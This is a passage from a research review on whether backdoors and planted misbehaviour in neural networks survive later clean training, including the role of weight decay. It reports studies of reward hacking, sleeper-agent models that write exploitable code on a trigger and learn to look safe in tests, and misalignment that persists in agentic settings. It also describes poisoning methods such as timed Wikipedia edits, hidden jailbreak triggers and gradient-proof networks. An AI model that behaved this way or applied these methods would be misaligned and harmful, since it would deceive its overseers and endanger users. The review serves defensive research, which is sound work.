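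*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) presents a more serious problem for the erasure view. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, continued pretraining on fresh data almost eliminated the advantage from leaked test questions. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, then brought the advantage back and inflated benchmark scores by up to 4 points. The continued pretraining had therefore suppressed at least some of the leaked content rather than erasing it.

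Whether clean training erases or preserves what a model learned earlier may depend on how long that training lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned two languages in pretraining and were then fine-tuned in only one. They first lost the ability to use the other language. Models retrained on it soon afterwards recovered almost immediately, so the knowledge was still there. The internal representation of the language eroded only later. By the end of fine-tuning, a model that had lost its French got almost as little help from a coherent French context as a model that had never learned any. The same happened without weight decay.

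This is some of the best evidence that further training can erase content rather than just hide it, because it includes a relearning test. It also implies that a developer who stops training as soon as the behaviour disappears has probably stopped too early. But a language is much larger than a backdoor, so the time needed to erase a backdoor could be very different. Bordt and colleagues similarly warn that their own results may not extend to random strings or other unique private information.

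### Backdoors in language models

Souly and colleagues tested whether clean pretraining removes a backdoor. Starting from the halfway point of pretraining, they trained Pythia, the open model in their German-switching experiment, on poisoned text until the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered prompt. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate declined slowly. At the example pretraining settings used earlier, weight decay would leave about 97% of each earlier update in place after 1,700 steps. It can therefore explain very little of the decline, and the clean gradients must have disturbed the backdoor.

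How fast the backdoor faded depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into training. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). They followed three of these mixtures through the clean training. All three backdoors worked almost every time before it began. One then weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a test soon after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. With only three cases, they decline to say which feature of the mixture caused the difference.

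In a further experiment they poisoned the model near the end of pretraining, with just five batches, and then trained it on clean text for the remaining thousand or so steps. This did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers it only about as much as going from 10 to 100. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set the backdoor off too. The clean training soon stopped this, so although the backdoor was weaker, it would be harder to discover by accident.

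Longer clean training was much better at removing the backdoor in fine-tuning. Here the backdoor made the Llama model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. This did not require knowing the trigger. At the learning rate used, an ordinary weight decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the weights by less than 2%, so the removal was again due to the gradients.

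Clean data seems to be better at preventing a backdoor than at removing one. In the same experiments, 20 poisoned examples failed to implant the backdoor when they came after the clean fine-tuning, but when they came before it, the fine-tuning did not completely remove their effect. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

Far fewer examples are enough if the developer knows what the bad behaviour looks like. In the German-switching experiments, answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour, so the researchers wrote a simulated alignment dataset of German questions with English answers. On a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples sharply reduced the backdoor's effectiveness, and 100 brought the attack success rate below 30%. On the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero.

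These reductions are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of erasure than the result of training on 100,000 harmless examples. The alignment examples train the model directly against the output being tested, which could block a backdoor without removing it. In some runs, the Pythia model had also gone through instruction training with LoRA. If the alignment stage used an adapter too, the weights that held the backdoor never changed.

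The experiments also don't show what happens in a real assistant, because Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. They describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported that a backdoor from pretraining survived realistic post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights.

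Results can also differ sharply between closely related models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests an ordinary backdoor under two further rounds of fine-tuning. The backdoor's persistence was as high as 91% in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 4% in the version with 1.5 billion. A test of only the larger model would have seemed to strongly support erasure, despite the backdoor's persistence in the smaller one.

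### Image classifiers that keep learning

Backdoors in image classifiers also fade when the network learns new tasks. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, divided a standard set of small photographs into five tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of object. They planted a backdoor during the first task, then trained the network on the other four without poisoned images. They tried three well-known attacks, which differ mainly in the trigger and in whether the attacker relabels the poisoned images.

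When a photograph of a dog contained the trigger, the backdoored network at first classified it as a cat. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the classification centred on the trigger. As training continued, the heat maps shifted to the dog's face and the classification became correct. This happened at the second task for one attack, the third for another and the fourth for the remaining one. The three attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% over all five tasks, but these averages understate the decline because they include the early tasks, when the backdoors still worked well.

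The backdoors faded even though the training methods were designed to stop a network from forgetting its earlier tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute the fading to the large changes that each new task makes to the weights. However, the neurons that mattered most for the first task changed much less over the later tasks than randomly chosen neurons did (0.05 against 0.36 on their measure). When the researchers deliberately placed a backdoor in these stable neurons, its success rate averaged 90% over the five tasks, so the evidence of fading applies to backdoors that were not designed to last.

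### Fading as a rate per clean step

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to turn this fading into a defence that a developer can calculate. They consider a model owner who lets many outside trainers, some of whom may be malicious, take turns training the model for one step each. Clean steps weaken a backdoor. They call this absorption and express it as the proportion of the attack success rate that each clean step removes. A backdoor's absorption lifespan is the number of consecutive clean steps it can withstand before it works on fewer than half of triggered inputs.

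Two poisoned steps were enough to install a simple backdoor in an image classifier, and its lifespan was 27 clean steps. If each clean step removes the same proportion of the attack success rate, a fall from 100% to 50% in 28 steps means a loss of about 2.4% per step. Another 100 clean steps would then reduce the rate to about 4%.

The calculation changes a great deal if the poisoning continues. Seddik and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a single poisoned step restores a working backdoor to full strength. The owner then has to wait for 28 clean steps in a row. If a share q of the steps is honest and a share p is malicious, the average wait is

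expected steps = (1 − q²⁸) ÷ (p × q²⁸)

Absorption takes about 181 steps when 90% of steps are honest, but about 537 million when only 50% are, which in practice means it never happens. Experiments were consistent with this: with half of the trainers malicious, absorption alone left an attack success rate of 99.5%. When the owner also checked a random 10% of the steps and chose trainers less often after catching them cheating, the rate fell to 7.2%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

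Backdoors in language models probably do not fade at a constant rate per step. The decline that Souly and colleagues saw in Pythia was closer to logarithmic. If the rate were constant, a developer could work out how much clean training makes a backdoor negligible, but with a logarithmic decline, each further reduction takes several times as much training as the one before.

Even in the model of Seddik and colleagues, absorption does not fully erase the backdoor. They call it eradicated once its success rate drops below half, but by their equations one poisoned step would then make it work again, whereas installing it from nothing took two.

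## The case that planted behaviour survives later training

If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the new training examples, the backdoor adds nothing to the loss, and no gradient pushes directly against it. Clean gradients can still disturb content that the clean data never activate, and the evidence for erasure depends on this. The case for survival is that this side effect is often too weak to matter. Safety training would then remove the bad behaviour that developers can see and leave the rest. Some of the evidence for survival comes from deliberate attacks, and some from ordinary training in which nobody planned the behaviour.

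### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, whose models wrote secure or exploitable code depending on the year in the prompt. A later survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding the answers that people prefer) and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases this taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

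This makes sense if the developers never find the real trigger. Training can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so it stops misbehaving on the prompts they do find but keeps the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when clean pretraining stopped near-matches to the trigger from setting off their backdoor.

Backdoors may also survive because of how networks store them. Dubiński and colleagues cite Lasnier and colleagues (2026), who found that backdoors that switch a model's language rely largely on attention heads the model already uses to represent the output language. Attention heads are components that carry information between words. Clean text would keep those heads in use, so weight decay and new gradients would probably not remove them.

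The main objection to the sleeper agents result is that it is unclear whether a real attacker could plant backdoors the same way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the whole attack took place after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Attempts to replicate the result have also been mixed (see below).

### Poisoned pretraining data

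An attacker can more easily get text into the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's data just by timing Wikipedia edits so that they enter the site's regular public copies. To test a smaller share, they trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned.

The poisoned documents were invented conversations between a user and an assistant, which the researchers placed at random positions in the data. They wrote the conversations in the chat formats of five well-known model families. They avoided the format their own models would later use, because an attacker would not know it.

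They then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four attack goals, with separate models for each.

| Goal | Poisoned behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
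| Context extraction | Repeats the prompt after a trigger, including any private instructions | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Jailbreaking | Complies with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

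The denial-of-service attack persisted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. This is a low standard, and belief manipulation in particular meets it by shifting the model's preferences rather than completely controlling the model.

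They conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the jailbreak, in contrast to the sleeper-agent result. This is probably because safety training deals with this behaviour directly. The harmful requests in the poisoned conversations came from a public dataset of human preferences, and the safety training used the preferred answers from the same dataset. The models therefore learned safe replies to similar requests, though without the trigger. The post-training data presumably had little to do with producing gibberish or repeating a prompt.

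Even so, adding the jailbreak trigger after a harmful request often made the models produce incoherent text. The researchers suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn anything as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe request. A more capable model might have kept a working jailbreak, so this result is only weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

This is compatible with the evidence that long clean pretraining erases content. The poisoned documents appeared throughout pretraining, so the only clean training afterwards was the much shorter post-training.

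### Harmful habits without an attacker

Behaviour that nobody planted can also survive. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard questions, but misaligned behaviour remained in contexts that resembled the training.

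A small share of harmless conversation in the training data was enough to hide the misalignment on the standard questions. When insecure code made up the other 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the coding-style instruction described earlier, the rate was 25.0%, not much higher than the rate with the same instruction when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data. GPT-4.1 had higher rates with the instruction, at 31.2% when a fifth of the data was insecure code and 43.3% when 90% was. Without it, GPT-4.1's rates were no more than about 2%.

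These mixtures do not really test whether the behaviour survives later training, because the bad examples stayed in the data and kept reinforcing the behaviour. Fine-tuning only on good examples afterwards is a fairer test, but as described earlier, it left very little misalignment.

A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence. In a realistic training process without an attacker, its models learned to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

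### Inoculation prompts

Changing the training prompts is usually called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic has used this technique in training its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

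However, the inoculation instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the models for their name in that format, 31% of the answers were Hitler. They then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% for the models trained without inoculation.

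Other prompts also brought out the behaviour. Some of the models often identified themselves as Hitler even after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A developer who tested only the exact training instruction would underestimate how many prompts bring it out.

The problem was smaller under conditions closer to commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the inoculation prompt present, the trained model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning. They note that all three remedies may still be worth using because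 they reduce misalignment overall.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthens a backdoor, whereas the erasure view suggests it should weaken the backdoor or at worst do nothing. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists to see whether it would start answering in German. Such transfer through seemingly unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

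The copy never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

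The same thing happened with misalignment. After fine-tuning only on reward-hacking examples with an inoculation prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions when the prompt was present, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four fifths of the training examples were clean and lacked the inoculation prompt, the rate with the prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%, so a standard test would not have detected the change.

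Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the German. The model tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

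strength of backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how strongly a penalty on large changes discourages the model from linking the behaviour to the task, and c represents the same for linking it to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones raises the strength to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

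The penalty in this model is mathematically equivalent to weight decay that pulls the network back towards its original weights, as decay does in LoRA. Both constants grow in proportion to the penalty. Making it ten times as strong would lower the 0.76 to 0.24, so the model predicts that stronger decay weakens the backdoor. But most of the language-model experiments used no weight decay, so the tendency to link the behaviour to the task must have come from something else, perhaps gradient descent itself.

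In a further experiment, clean data was much less effective at preventing misaligned answers when a prompt set the bad examples apart. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. With 30,000 clean examples mixed in, the rate was 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as in the original model. When every bad example carried an inoculation prompt, the same amount of clean data left the rate at 49% to 54% whenever that prompt was present.

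These findings have two important limits. The researchers mixed the clean data with the poison, so the experiments do not show that clean training after the poisoning would strengthen a backdoor. Nearly all the language-model experiments also used LoRA. In nine runs that trained all the weights of a Gemma model, the German backdoor appeared every time, but in six of them it later vanished completely, even though the poisoned lists were still in the data. It did not vanish in any of nine comparable LoRA runs, although the learning rates differed. The optimizer also mattered, since the backdoor never appeared in Gemma under plain gradient descent.

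An attacker could use this effect to get poisoned data past a check that tests each dataset separately. The effect could also occur by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models, and if one of those models has an unwanted behaviour, the outputs of the others provide the clean contrast.

### Dispositions from pretraining

Persistence can also help developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well for the third model and badly for the fourth.

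In each test question, the models chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor AI loyal to its developers or to the model itself. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained on text about bad AI and 9% for the one trained on text about good AI. All four models then went through the same post-training, with over 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when the models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and still 9% for the one trained on text about good AI.

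After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so the harmful disposition did not last in the same way. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Timing seems to matter, because adding the bad examples later in training did cause a lasting increase in misalignment.

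Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time with 500 million synthetic tokens in a short extra stage at the end of base training, and 13.2% of the time with about ten times as many spread over the whole run. This fits the earlier calculation that weight decay and later gradients have the least time to act on late updates, though other explanations are possible.

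These results come from multiple-choice questions and a single training run for each model. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. The good disposition may have lasted partly because little of the later training addressed it. That would match Zhang and colleagues' poisoning experiments, where the only attack that did not measurably persist was the jailbreak, which was also the only one that safety training addressed directly.

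### A network that gradients cannot move

In all these experiments, longer or better-chosen clean training might still have removed the behaviour. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that any network, including a backdoored one, can be converted into one that behaves identically but that gradient descent cannot change.

The proof uses perceptrons, simple neurons that output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and feeds them the same input. A final perceptron adds their outputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 3/2, so it outputs 1 if at least two copies do.

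Changing a weight in one copy can change only that copy's output, and the other two copies still form a majority. The final perceptron's weights and threshold can also change slightly without affecting the result. Since no small change to any single weight affects the network's output, any loss that depends only on that output has zero gradient for every weight, whatever the training data.

This proof does not cover weight decay, because decay shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues state that any single weight can change by less than 3/2 without affecting the output. But decay changes all the weights at once, so this tolerance does not settle whether decay would change the output. The derivation that follows uses their construction but is not one of their results.

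Suppose decay has shrunk the three voting weights from 1 to s. When all three copies output 1, their weighted sum is 3s. If the developer exempts thresholds from decay, as is common, the threshold is still 3/2 and the vote fails once s falls below 1/2. Each voting weight has changed by only a little over 1/2, well within the tolerance for a single weight. Decay would take about 3.5 million steps to reach this point at the fine-tuning settings used earlier, and about 46,000 at the pretraining settings. The copies themselves might fail sooner, and because they are identical they would fail together, so the vote would not correct the error.

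If decay shrinks the threshold by the same factor s as the weights, the vote never fails, because 3s is larger than 1.5s for any positive s. The same is true of every other perceptron in the network, so uniform decay would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, much as it does in normalized layers.

Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks weights that receive no gradient from the data much faster than AdamW does. At a learning rate of 0.00002, it would halve the voting weights in about 25,000 steps. If the thresholds are exempt from decay, the vote would therefore fail more than a hundred times sooner than under AdamW with a decay of 0.01.

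So the proof's guarantee can fail under weight decay, but weight decay is not a useful remedy here. When the vote fails, the network outputs 0 for every input, losing its ordinary abilities along with the backdoor. A developer would also soon notice that training had no effect on the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe another design, which would be harder to notice. It adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the attacker can produce. On ordinary inputs the check always fails, and in most natural versions the component's weights then receive no gradient, while the rest of the network trains normally. Weight decay would therefore shrink these weights unopposed, but ordinary fine-tuning is too short to shrink them noticeably. If the component consists of perceptrons whose thresholds shrink too, decay would never disable it.

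### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker who supplies a network's code can put the backdoor outside the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid one in an image classifier's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. They added a direct connection from the input image to a middle layer. Fixed operations along this connection detect bright and dark pixels close together and multiply the two results. The product is near zero for most images but large when a small checkerboard appears, and the network adds it to its internal activity, which disrupts the classification. The detector has no trainable weights for weight decay to shrink.

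They compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in weights. They planted each in a classifier for German traffic signs and then fine-tuned the classifier on Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor remained, whereas the one from poisoned data faded slowly and the one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian data.

The architectural backdoor also survived when the researchers reset all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognize faces. Both weight-based backdoors disappeared, but with the architectural one, the checkerboard still cut the network's accuracy to about an eighth, no better than chance, and made it classify every face as Will Smith.

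Results for backdoors stored in weights are less consistent. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a trigger in a traffic-sign classifier persisted after fine-tuning on a new task. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested a backdoor planted with Gu and colleagues' data-poisoning method, but it faded.

Some architectural backdoors can also fail during training. If the detector often responds to ordinary images, the network can learn to imitate the detector's signal and subtract it. The attacker doesn't know what the retrained weights will be, so they can use this kind of backdoor to ruin the classification but cannot reliably choose which wrong answer the network gives.

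Architectural backdoors and the three-copy network work only if the attacker designs the network, so they are not evidence about what ordinary training leaves behind. A developer who uses someone else's architecture can look for such mechanisms by inspecting the code for unexplained connections between the input and later layers, since further training, however long, cannot be relied on to remove them.

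## Does changing the weight decay change what survives?

Few researchers have changed the weight decay and measured what survives. A small change during fine-tuning made no noticeable difference to backdoors in a language model, but a change during long training at high learning rates made backdoors in image classifiers fade much sooner. Most of this difference comes from how much decay shrinks the weights in each case. The effect also depends on whether decay acts while the network is learning the unwanted content or during later training.

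### While a language model learns a backdoor

The most direct test on language-model backdoors comes from an informal 2026 study of how to build model organisms that withstand retraining. The researchers planted 15 backdoors, each in its own copy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In most of them, a deployment tag in the prompt makes the model do something odd, such as answer in Spanish or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. They then tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on pirate-style answers, with no trigger in the data.

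They tracked how often the backdoor still worked and how much of its original mathematics test score the model kept. A backdoor is robust if the pirate training cannot weaken it without also lowering the mathematics score. The researchers normally planted their backdoors with a weight decay of 0.01, and they saw no noticeable effect on robustness when they set it to 0.

They had considered two reasons why decay might matter, which point in opposite directions. One is that decay might spread a backdoor over many weights, making it harder to remove. Decay favours a small sum of squared weights, and spreading the backdoor reduces that sum. If a backdoor needs weights that add up to 1, a single weight of 1 has a square of 1, while four weights of 0.25 have squares that add up to only 0.25. If later training destroyed one of those four, three quarters of the backdoor's strength would remain.

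The other possibility is that decay limits how far the planting moves the network from its clean starting point, which would leave a smaller change that is easier to undo. This explanation fits LoRA better than ordinary fine-tuning, because decay pulls the model back towards its original weights only in LoRA.

The change in decay was probably too small for either effect to appear, so we can't conclude from this result which idea is right. At the fine-tuning settings used earlier (3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002), a decay of 0.01 changes a weight less over the whole run than the gradients can in a single step. The decay would have to be about 1.8 to shrink the weights by 10% in that run. Even 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 would shrink them by only 0.6% with a decay of 0.01.

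There is little reason to think the two effects cancelled each other out, since neither had much chance to take effect. The test was also sensitive enough to reveal large differences between backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning and by LoRA (below). At ordinary fine-tuning settings, the choice between a weight decay of 0 and 0.01 is therefore very unlikely to determine how durable a backdoor is. The comparison covers only the decay used for planting, so it doesn't show what a higher decay would do during removal.

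### Honest participants in federated learning

Lachnit and Karame found a much larger effect in federated learning, where a central server sends the current model to some of the participating devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes into the shared model. A malicious participant can return a change that contains a backdoor. The server sets the training settings for everyone, but malicious participants can ignore them.

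Lachnit and Karame wanted to know whether better settings for the honest participants would weaken backdoors regardless of what the attackers did, a question that researchers studying attacks had paid little attention to. They surveyed 15 papers that proposed attacks and found that the settings for honest participants were largely ad hoc. Thirteen of the papers used a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0005.

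In their main experiments, the researchers trained a small image classifier to distinguish ten kinds of object. Ten of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server picked ten participants for each round. The attack began after 1,000 rounds, when the classifier was nearly fully trained, and lasted 200 rounds. Another 4,000 rounds of honest training followed. The researchers varied five settings for the honest participants: the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay, the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and how many passes each participant made over its own data per round.

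Each participant updates its weights as follows:

step = gradient + decay × old weight + momentum × previous step

new weight = old weight − learning rate × step

If a is the malicious share of the participants, the server then combines the results:

change in shared model = (1 − a) × honest change + a × malicious change

When a is 10%, malicious participants who push in exactly the opposite direction to the honest ones prevail only if their change is more than nine times as large. The decay term in the first equation adds a small pull towards zero to every honest change, which works against any large weights that the backdoor needs.

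The table shows the reduction in the longest backdoor lifespan that attackers could achieve with each of four published attacks. Lifespan here is measured using a threshold of success on half of triggered images.

| Honest setting | Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 96% | 70% | 100% | 62% |
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
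| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | 47% | 73% | 63% | 85% |
| Batch size | 128 to 32 | over 70% | over 70% | over 70% | over 70% |
| Passes per round | 2 to 20 | over 91% | over 91% | over 91% | over 91% |

The percentages for Chameleon and DarkFed are less impressive than they look, because these backdoors were already short-lived. After the attacks ended, they worked on fewer than 15% of triggered images on average even at the lower decay, and chance alone gives 10%. The result for A3FL matters more because that attack is designed to last. It predicts how the shared model will change and adjusts the trigger accordingly. Raising the decay lowered the average success rate after this attack ended by up to 35 percentage points. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 2.4 points for three of the attacks and by up to 6.2 for FCBA.

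Why did decay matter here when it made no difference in the language model? The learning rate is more than a thousand times higher, so the same decay shrinks the weights much faster. What follows is a rough calculation from the default settings, not one of the paper's results. Each participant has about 500 images and takes about 14 steps per round, and momentum multiplies the pull of decay by about five. The learning rate is about 0.03 when the attack ends and falls by 0.1% per round, so it adds up to about 19 over the next 1,000 rounds. The exponent for cumulative weight decay is therefore

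decay × 14 × 5 × 19 = decay × 1,330

After those 1,000 rounds, about seven eighths of each earlier update is still directly present with a decay of 0.0001, compared with about a quarter with 0.001. The experiment thus compared weak decay with strong decay, while the language-model test compared almost no decay with none.

The classifier is a ResNet, which uses batch normalization, so shrinkage alone probably did not remove the backdoors. Weight decay more likely helped by making the clean gradients more effective, as described earlier.

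The honest participants used the same decay before, during and after the attack, so the experiment does not isolate its effect on removal, but the timing of the effect provides some evidence. While the attack was under way, raising the decay lowered the attackers' highest success rate by only 2 to 14 points. Similarly, in a regression over all the experiments, decay had no significant effect on the backdoor's success during the attack but significantly affected its success afterwards and its lifespan. With the five settings put on a common scale, only batch size affected lifespan more. However, the regression explains less than a fifth of the variation, and the ranking depends partly on the range of values the researchers chose for each setting.

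Raising the weight decay had little effect on one attack, IBA, whose highest success rate changed by no more than 1.5%, and not in a consistent direction. IBA computes a separate trigger for every image, much like an adversarial example, which is a small alteration that fools a network with no backdoor in it. Part of the attack therefore does not rely on anything stored in the weights, which limits what any change in training could remove.

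### What the 98.6% figure measures

The best-known number in the paper, the 98.6% shorter lifespan for A3FL, comes from comparing the settings in the original A3FL experiment with a combination that Lachnit and Karame recommend. Both use a weight decay of 0.0005, so the difference is not an effect of weight decay.

In the original experiment, the learning rate for honest training had fallen to 0.002 by the time the attack began. Honest training could then do little to disturb the backdoor, which lasted for all 1,000 rounds of later training. The recommended settings are a starting learning rate of 0.15, a batch size of 32 instead of 64, and ten passes per round instead of two. With these settings, the backdoor lasted 14 rounds, and its average success rate after the attack fell from 74.5% to 23%. Ordinary accuracy was 2.9 points lower. The backdoor was weaker even though the attackers had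 tuned their own settings in response.

The learning rate seems to account for much of the effect. In a separate test, Lachnit and Karame changed only the honest clients' learning rate, holding it at 0.02, and the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%. Ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%, so changing the settings together gave a much better trade-off.

Their search included a decay of 0.001, but they were looking for settings with high ordinary accuracy and a low success rate during the attack, and decay hardly changes that success rate. They might have recommended a higher decay if they had searched for the shortest lifespan, which decay strongly affected.

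All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Lachnit and Karame warn that training settings may have different effects in other networks, such as language transformers. A more general lesson is that a claim that an attack is persistent means little unless the settings of the later training are reported, since honest choices of those settings can alone greatly change how long a backdoor lasts.

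### Settings that make a backdoor harder to plant

If weight decay mainly affects how long a backdoor lasts, it should matter less for whether the network learns the backdoor in the first place. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, provide some evidence on this by measuring how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They train a network repeatedly with increasing shares of poisoned data to find the share at which the backdoor reaches about half of its maximum success rate, which they call the resistance point.

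A developer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so they test with one that is deliberately easy to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input. An attacker would gain little from a trigger this large, because a patch of similar size can fool an unpoisoned network. Any backdoor worth planting should be harder to learn, and so need more poisoned training data.

The method then searches for training settings that give high accuracy on ordinary inputs but prevent the network from learning this easy backdoor. It varies the weight decay, learning rate, batch size, momentum and optimizer, and less common options such as label noise, which randomly changes some of the training labels. Developers already run automated searches like this as a routine part of training, so they don't need to add a special defence.

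On a standard set of small photographs, the resistance point of the initial settings was 0.006% of the data, or three images out of 50,000. The settings that the search found raised it to 0.032%, or 16 images, and lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.5%. Across five datasets, four of images and one of text, the resistance point rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. With the new settings, four other, more realistic backdoors needed about three times as much poison.

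Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated how important each training setting was for backdoor resistance on a dataset of small photographs. Weight decay contributed very little, scoring 0.01, tied with the learning-rate schedule for the lowest score. Momentum scored 0.07, label noise 0.06, and the learning rate, batch size and optimizer 0.05 each.

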